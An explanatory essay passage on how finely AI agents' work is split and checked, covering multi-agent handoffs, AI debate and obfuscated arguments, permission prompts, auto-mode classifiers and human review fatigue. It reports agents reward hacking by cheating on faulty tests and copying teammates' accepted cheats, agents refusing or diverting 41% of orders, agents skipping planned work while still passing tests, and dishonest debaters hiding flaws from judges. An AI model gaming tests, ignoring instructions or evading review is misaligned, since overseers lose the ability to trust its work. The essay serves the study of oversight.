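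Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several facts in sequence, and divided a fixed number of reasoning tokens among the agents in each team. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, some teams did better than a single agent. With larger budgets, the single agent was always best or statistically tied for best, though the gaps could be small. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a team working in sequence averaged 37.6%, and a team that debated averaged 38.0%.

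### What gets lost in a handoff

The loss was much larger in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 conversations between AI systems and simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the multi-agent team, one agent planned the work and talked to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. The models were small or mid-sized, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family.

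The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's main technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. About three-quarters of that gap came from conversations in which the team used up its token allowance before finishing. The team also cost between 1.4 and 3.1 times as much as the single agent.

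Much of the trouble arose between the planner and the database agent. The planner had never seen the database tools' definitions. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only 25% of the time. The database agent corrected some orders that named a tool that didn't exist or used the wrong input names, and it refused or diverted 41% of the orders. In a small trial, showing the planner the definitions raised the share carried out as written to 72%, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment with this change. Their result therefore applies to a team with a serious flaw, and a better design might lose less.

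They also tested a single agent that planned each action, reviewed its plan and then acted, all in one context. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the telephone company's tasks, this agent succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for an ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. With a smaller OpenAI model on the same tasks, the agent that reviewed its plans also beat the team, and on the airline's tasks all three systems performed about equally.

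Planning and reviewing in small steps therefore did little harm to accuracy as long as the agent kept its context, though it used about five times as many tokens. The loss of accuracy came either from dividing the work between agents or from the planner being unable to see the tool definitions. The team included a policy adviser partly to prevent improper changes to the database, but the team made about as many of these as the single agent did, and it more often failed to make changes that it should have made.

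### Which jobs can be cut finely

Handoffs explain much of the difference between the million-step puzzle and the customer service team. As a simple illustration, suppose each handoff passes on everything the next piece of work needs with probability $q$. A job of $s$ steps in pieces of $m$ then succeeds with probability of about

$$p^{s}\,q^{s/m}$$

Voting can bring the first factor close to 1, but it can't improve the second, because every voter receives the same incomplete message. The table assumes the migration's three hundred commands and uses invented values of 99.9% for $p$ and 99% for $q$.

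| Commands in each piece | Chance of success without voting | Chance if voting removes every error within a piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 55% | 74% |
| 100 | 72% | 97% |

In the Towers of Hanoi, $q$ is almost exactly 1 because the position of the disks tells the next step everything it needs to know, so the smallest steps work best. When handoffs lose even a little information, larger pieces work better, and at this accuracy voting on pieces of 100 commands costs only about 10% more than voting on single commands.

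The migration includes both kinds of job. Putting ten thousand postal addresses into a standard format is like the puzzle, since each address contains everything a call needs and the calls can run at the same time. Voting still won't help with an address format that the model always misreads. Finding which of forty programs still read the old tables is more like the financial research, since separate agents can each examine a few programs and dividing the work may improve the result.

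When filling in the missing countries, however, a hundred calls that are each given a billing address in London may all return the same wrong country unless the scaffold passes on the finding about the Dublin branch. Byrnes's argument that close supervision would cripple an agent is strongest for work like this, where the information a step needs is spread across the whole project.

The company can still review such work in small steps without isolating each one. The agent can keep its full context and stop after every command for approval, as long as the reviewer has enough of that context too. The company then loses some of the protection that separate contexts provide against hidden influences, such as a user's suggestion.

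Extra checking also helps more at some steps than others. Yang and Shi cite an analysis of an earlier version of their customer service test, in which each deviation from the correct database changes cut the odds of success by over 90%, while lookup mistakes had little effect. In the migration, a scaffold could let the agent run queries without a vote and require votes only for commands that alter records.

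## Faults that no single step shows

A company that checks a job step by step usually assumes that if every step is acceptable, the finished job is too. The migration can break this assumption in at least three ways.

Small errors can add up. Suppose a company has an agent convert 10,000 customer records in forty stages, and accepts any stage that loses no more than ten records. Every stage can pass while the company loses 400 records, or 4% of the total.

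Steps that are sensible on their own can also conflict. Suppose one agent stores order totals in cents, and another writes an invoicing script that reads them as euros. A reviewer who sees only one of these steps has no reason to object, but together they multiply every bill by a hundred.

The goal may be wrong. The agent can delete the old tables without a mistake when the company should have kept them for the billing department. People can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

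More careful checking of each step wouldn't help in any of these cases, because every step meets the standard its reviewer applies.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes a step is wrong, but nobody can tell which one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem from tests of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. Each debater supports an answer with smaller claims, an opponent challenges one, and they repeat this until the dispute is about something the judge can settle. As in factored cognition, nobody has to understand the whole argument. In the tests, people played all the roles and argued about physics problems.

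The researchers found that dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. They had hoped that an honest debater could lead the judge straight to the faulty claim, however long the argument was.

A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim, $F$. The debater picks a statement $A$ that seems about 50% likely to be true, and claims both that $A$ is true and that if $A$ is true, so is $F$. Together these claims imply $F$, so one of them must be false. It is the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true, so an opponent who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which to challenge. The debater can then defend each claim the same way, with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims,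 and exactly one of them is false.

If one of 1,000 steps is flawed, a reviewer who inspects 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The reviewer would have to inspect 500 to have a 50% chance. If 100 of the steps were flawed, a reviewer who inspected 20 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

The reviewer can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to favour the right side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.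 They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes debate between AI systems so that the one checking a claim doesn't have to find the error in it. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

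In each round the prover earns

$$\rho^{-k}\,s\,(z-\hat p)$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $\hat p$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim now under discussion. The prover sets $s$ to 1 to call that probability too low, −1 to call it too high and 0 to accept it. The scoring program draws an answer to each new subclaim from the estimator's latest probabilities, and $z$ is 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 if they make it false. In the last round, $z$ is the judge's verdict. The number of rounds left is $k$, and $\rho$ is usually well above 1, so later rounds count for more.

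Suppose the estimator gives a 30% chance that the old tables are safe to delete, and then gives the subclaims probabilities that together imply a 90% chance. A prover who said the 30% estimate was too low earns on average 0.6 times that round's weight.

When the prover offers an obfuscated argument, the estimator can doubt each subclaim equally. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will usually pick a true one, whose estimated probability of being true is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover then breaks that subclaim down in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw it can't locate.

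However, an estimator can also use small doubts to defeat an honest prover. To prevent this, the honest prover's argument has to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then however those errors coincide,

$$\Pr(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose a claim counts as true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. That majority disappears once a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong. If a random quarter are wrong, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. But an argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps fails if one is wrong. If that step is equally likely to be any of them, each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 1,000.

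Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim correctly. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can stop that prover from gaining on average, even if the argument is unstable. The method therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid rewarding false ones. In July 2026 they corrected the definition of stability, because the earlier definition had caused an error in the main theorem.

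The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. It also holds only if the final human judgments are right and training finds the strategies that the proof describes. The bound on the estimator's computation grows by more than eight times with each extra subclaim in a round, so the prover can use only a few subclaims per round.

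Barnes, replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the work by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), pointed out that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes doesn't think the method solves the original physics examples. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the basic claims, but leave open how often real questions have such evidence.

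A later method gives a guarantee for each question. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the opponent rejects any breakdown that is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how the subclaims combine. If the claim is false, the opponent has at least a 1 in $\rho$ chance of picking a false subclaim. With $\rho$ equal to 4 and three levels of subclaims, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, so about 290 debates would expose it 99% of the time.

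Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts. By their bound, a checker needs at least 800 verdicts to be right 90% of the time about an argument in which all 1,000 steps must hold.

There is little evidence so far on how these methods work in training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text. The pair learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can find, but they used a model with only 1 billion parameters, which may have been too weak to argue well. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports better results from training models to debate maths problems. When researchers trained a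 model directly on an AI judge's scores, the scores kept rising while true accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy rose along with the scores.

### When nobody owns the result

Even an obvious fault can survive if every worker looks at only one part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided a programming job among eight coders. The agents in each team were copies of the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals.

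In one task, AI agents working alone or in teams built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set, which would cost an average of $1,445 across all 100 patients. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

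In another task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation and attract views, though the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. When writing consulting proposals, teams of Opus 4.1 agents also scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but most of the other models showed smaller gaps.

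The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem for someone else. They had another model read the records of each run. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the combined program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. On the recommender task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so even the sepsis figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

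Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points. For sepsis, the improvement is in the share of cases caught. For the recommender, it is in the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
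| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. Having agents review each other's parts didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

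### Errors that spread

Checking many workers separately is more reassuring if they make mistakes independently, as the simple analysis of voting assumes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that agents that can see each other's work often don't make mistakes independently. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test, such as writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test.

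When working alone, 7% of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

At these rates, three agents working independently would all cheat about 0.03% of the time. If the first works alone and the other two then see any cheat it got accepted, all three would cheat about 6% of the time, roughly 180 times as often. Their agreement would then be very weak evidence that the work was honest.

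Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. A reviewer can therefore judge a step correctly and still leave it in the record, where it influences later steps. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A warning from an honest agent helped most when it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, and 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted. Handing over to a fresh agent also helped. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were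 39% and 32%.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### Checking the whole

An engineer who reviews the migration plan before work starts can ask whether the company should delete the old tables at all. Barnes and Christiano added a similar check to debate, because dishonest debaters could make claims that were each true but misleading together. They let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the answer. Reviewing the plan takes time from someone who knows both the business and the database, and that person has to repeat the review whenever the agent changes the plan. The review also can't reveal a conflict that arises later, such as the one between cents and euros.

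The company can write down properties that must hold throughout the migration, such as that no more than ten customers disappear in total and that the orders add up to the same amount in both databases. A program can test these after every stage for very little money, so forty small losses can't go unnoticed. Most of the work is deciding what to require, and nobody will write a rule about billing software they have forgotten. Someone also has to make sure the tests happen. In the sepsis experiment, the written specification improved results, apparently because it made agents more cautious in their own parts, but it didn't make them more likely to test the combined program.

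A trial run that used a copy of the data and printed a few invoices at the end would reveal the conflict over cents and euros. The company would have to pay for the copy, the computing time and, if the trial failed, an engineer's search for the cause. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which someone has to write and keep away from the agents.

One reviewer with the full record can notice connections between distant steps, but this is probably the slowest check to do by hand. Reading 300 commands at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours, and any of the 44,850 pairs could conflict. An AI reviewer would be faster but might miss connections in such a long text. The reviewer also needs a clear duty to check the work as a whole and the authority to change it. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, a safety lead often helped, but review by the manager, who had divided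 the work and could read all the files, didn't reliably help.

None of these checks can reliably find one bad inference in a thousand-step argument that the old tables are safe to delete. Instead of depending on that argument, the company can block access to the tables for a full billing cycle before deleting them. This means storing them for a few more weeks. If the billing department's software still needs the tables, it will fail while an engineer can still restore access, and billing will be interrupted only briefly.

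## Where deployed agents are checked and which way step size is moving

A company that uses an agent has to decide when a person checks the agent's work. In the migration, an engineer could approve every command, approve the plan and let the agent carry it out, approve only the commands that look risky, or review the finished database.

| Arrangement | What the engineer sees | What the engineer can still prevent or undo | How it can fail |
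|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every command | One command at a time, usually without its effects | Everything, because the command hasn't run yet | After two hundred harmless queries, the engineer approves the deletion without reading it |
| Approve the plan | The intended stages, including "delete the old tables" | Everything, because work hasn't started | The plan leaves out the billing software, or the agent later departs from the plan |
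| Approve risky commands | The few commands that a rule or a program stops | Those commands, and anything else with a backup | The program lets through a command whose danger depends on something it doesn't know |
| Review the finished work | The new database, the test results and the log | Whatever has a backup | The old tables are gone before anyone looks |

Claude Code originally used the first arrangement. By default it asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This gives the engineer many chances to prevent harm but little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line. If the agent has put the deletion inside a script, the prompt shows only the command to run it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your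 Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts in 31 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session.

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor also have plan modes, in which the agent studies the code and proposes changes before making any. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about such plans. One had received a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction mentioned only in another team's wiki. Similarly, an engineer who doesn't know that the billing department uses the old tables won't notice that the plan leaves this out. Six of the ten skimmed plans, limited their reading time or just approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to reverse the work or inspect the result later.

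Anthropic brought the third arrangement to Claude Code in March 2026 under the name auto mode, and in August made it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Before each command runs, a classifier model judges whether it is acceptable or risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks a command, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving commands by hand.

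The classifier would probably recognise the deletion of the old tables as destructive. But it also considers what the user asked for, so it might allow the deletion if the engineer had approved a plan that included it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some violations when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents doing more than they were asked while using only permitted files, which a rule about file access won't catch.

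Some limits work without anyone approving the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do much damage, though someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. The agent can rehearse there on a copy of the records, but it eventually has to change the real database. Developers also give agents standing instructions, such as which code libraries to avoid. The person relying on these instructions may not have written them, and one developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) thought another team had probably set up the agents.

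Reviewing only the finished work often leaves time to fix mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. At that rate, however, a job of three hundred commands would include two or three that can't be undone.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all the commands are fine or users have stopped reading them. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous one still approves 99.9% of commands, close to the 100% approved by a reviewer who reads nothing.

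To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

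The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Adding a tester's review after the classifier would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have got past both. This is good evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, but weaker evidence about how people and the classifier compare in real work. The testers weren't risking their own code, clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for a classifier to recognise, and Anthropic was testing its own product. In real use, Anthropic also found that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

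Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of commands, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains many more decisions than a command. If users objected to 3% of individual decisions, they would object to at least one decision in 39% of plans that contained 16 independent decisions. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a revision.

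Experienced users approve fewer actions by hand. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less reassuringly, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

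Reviews of finished code show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as people gained experience reviewing code written by agents, they approved more of it and their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Better code could explain both changes, but *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Approval rose with a reviewer's own experience, while the calendar date made almost no difference, and approval of code written by people didn't rise over the same months. Even so, experienced reviewers may have learned to give agents easier work, so planting a fault would be a better test here too.

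### Experiments with plans and steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people earlier helps. In the study, 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The initial plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three. The table shows how often the agent ended up with the right result.

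| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but most didn't. In the alarm task, participants who could edit the plan often made a correct plan worse. In the trip task, the plan was fine but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so only people who supervised its actions could correct the mistake. Involvement therefore helped when it came at the stage where the agent went wrong, but nobody knows in advance which stage that will be.

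Taking part didn't help people judge when to trust the agent. He and colleagues counted a judgment as correct if the participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half the judgments were correct in every group. For the three tasks that started with flawed plans, no group got more than 27% right, because most people trusted a plan that looked well organised. Taking part also demanded more effort and lowered participants' confidence. Current agents would make fewer of GPT-3.5's mistakes, but their flawed plans probably look at least as convincing.

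Felder and colleagues tried to make plans easier to question. Their system, Waypoint, lists the agent's assumptions, shows the evidence for each, and lets the developer comment on any part. Sixteen developers planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they spent 18 minutes on review and revision instead of about 8. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6, and corrected the software's required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7.

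They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they did no better on a quiz about it. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A developer who feels ready to approve a plan may not understand it any better.

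Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision. They followed 31 of the 33 requests that developers had added to Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. The requests differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the missed requests show that approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. One agent skipped the planned web and mobile changes and still passed every test of the requested behaviour. Agents that worked without a plan also passed every test, so those tests couldn't measure what the plans had contributed.

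Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested pausing agents partway through a task so that users could check their work. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. In one condition they checked only the final result, and in the other the agent also stopped at points chosen to minimise total time. The extra checks made tasks 13.5% faster on average, and 81% of participants preferred them. They shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

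Every run in the comparison contained a mistake, which favours extra checks. How much they save depends on how often the agent errs. Suppose it gets each step right with probability $p$, nobody looks for $n$ steps, and a mistake spoils everything after it. Then the average number of steps to redo is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(1-p^k\right)$$

because the agent has to redo step $k$ if it made a mistake at or before that point. In the shopping task, Zhou and colleagues assumed eight steps of 20 seconds, each with an 87.5% chance of being right. With one check at the end, the agent redoes 3.4 steps on average, which takes 68 seconds. Another check halfway cuts this to 2.2 steps, or 44 seconds, so it pays for itself if it takes less than 24 seconds. If the agent were right 99% of the time, the halfway check would save only about 3 seconds. (This simplified version leaves out the time spent finding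 the mistake and any new mistakes in the repeated steps.)

More reliable agents therefore give users a good reason to check less often when a mistake would only waste time. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a table. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### How much happens between checks

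Agents still mostly work for short periods between checks. Half of all Claude Code turns in Anthropic's February study lasted less than about 45 seconds. The growth in working time described at the start was in the longest 0.1% of turns. That growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that it came from users becoming more willing to leave the agent alone, as well as from better models. Those turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

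Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured step size in actions, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average. The figure was about five for people who knew little about the task and about twelve for experts. Users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who mainly decides what to do may never consider a choice such as filling in missing countries from the billing address.

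People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public interface, the February study found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly makes up for the lower human involvement by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But an agent stops only when it recognises that it is unsure. The migration agent didn't ask anything at 2 a.m. because it saw that every record had arrived.

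By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. Auto mode restores a check on each action, but a program does the checking instead of a person. Agents are therefore doing more work between human checks.

### A forecast from 2023

In 2023, Paul Christiano argued that researchers should publish more about what language models can do, even if this sped up the development of agents. He thought that, at a given level of capability, a system is safer if it relies more on an agent built from parts people can understand and less on a larger model. Such an agent takes steps that its model expects a person to approve of, so developers don't have to train it towards a measurable goal it could game. It can use weaker models, which he considered less likely to deceive their developers. People can also see what passes between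 the parts and intervene there.

A critic replied that splitting up tasks improved performance on almost nothing, and that AutoGPT, an early agent of this kind, didn't work. The critic expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would move planning inside the model and make chains of thought less faithful. Another commenter pointed to Voyager, a Minecraft agent that depended on its scaffold, and the critic accepted it as a good example.

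Christiano expected written reasoning, tools and task-splitting to have a growing advantage over immediate answers. He thought that models trained on whole tasks would still reason in steps that people could at least superficially follow, and that this training would make only a small difference to how well agents worked. He gave a 50% chance that splitting tasks into parts with separate contexts would obviously help about as much as chain of thought does.

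Christiano was largely right about the form. In late 2026, leading models still write out their reasoning, and agents still use commands and tools made for people. The critic was right that training on results would spread, as it did with DeepSeek's R1, and the effect of that training seems more than marginal. The critic's worry about faithfulness has also partly come true. Some words in models' reasoning have drifted from their ordinary meanings, and Astra can do more without writing anything down.

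The evidence on separate contexts is mixed. They helped GPT-5 a lot with some long texts, but across Kim and colleagues' six sets of tasks, teams of agents did about as well as a single agent. Separate contexts have not shown a general gain close to the one from chain of thought.

Christiano's safety argument depended on both the training and the form staying the same, because an agent trained on final scores can learn to game them through the same readable commands. In 2023, Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before they did any serious gaming. That now looks too optimistic, since some agents in Vaid's experiments cheated even when working alone. The readable form still helps, because a reviewer who opens the program can see the cheating.

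### More code for each reviewer

Someone still has to review the code, though, and there is far more of it. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it line by line.

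Suppose that in 2024 it took 20 minutes to review the code one engineer produced in a day. At the same pace, 45 times as much code would take 15 hours to review. An engineer with three hours for review could read a fifth of it. Even if each line were only a tenth as likely to contain a mistake, the code would contain four and a half times as many mistakes.

The amount of code is a poor measure of work, and some code, such as routine tests, may need little reading. Even after any plausible correction for this, engineers could not review everything as closely as before. They have to rely more on automatic checks and choose which code to read themselves. The studies of code review suggest that they already pay less attention to agents' work as they gain experience.

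An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding, usually with three or four sessions running at once, and checks in when he needs to. When work touches other teams, he goes back to reviewing each item himself. Under the same rule, the migration engineer would have stopped to review the deletion of the old tables, provided the engineer knew the billing department was using them.
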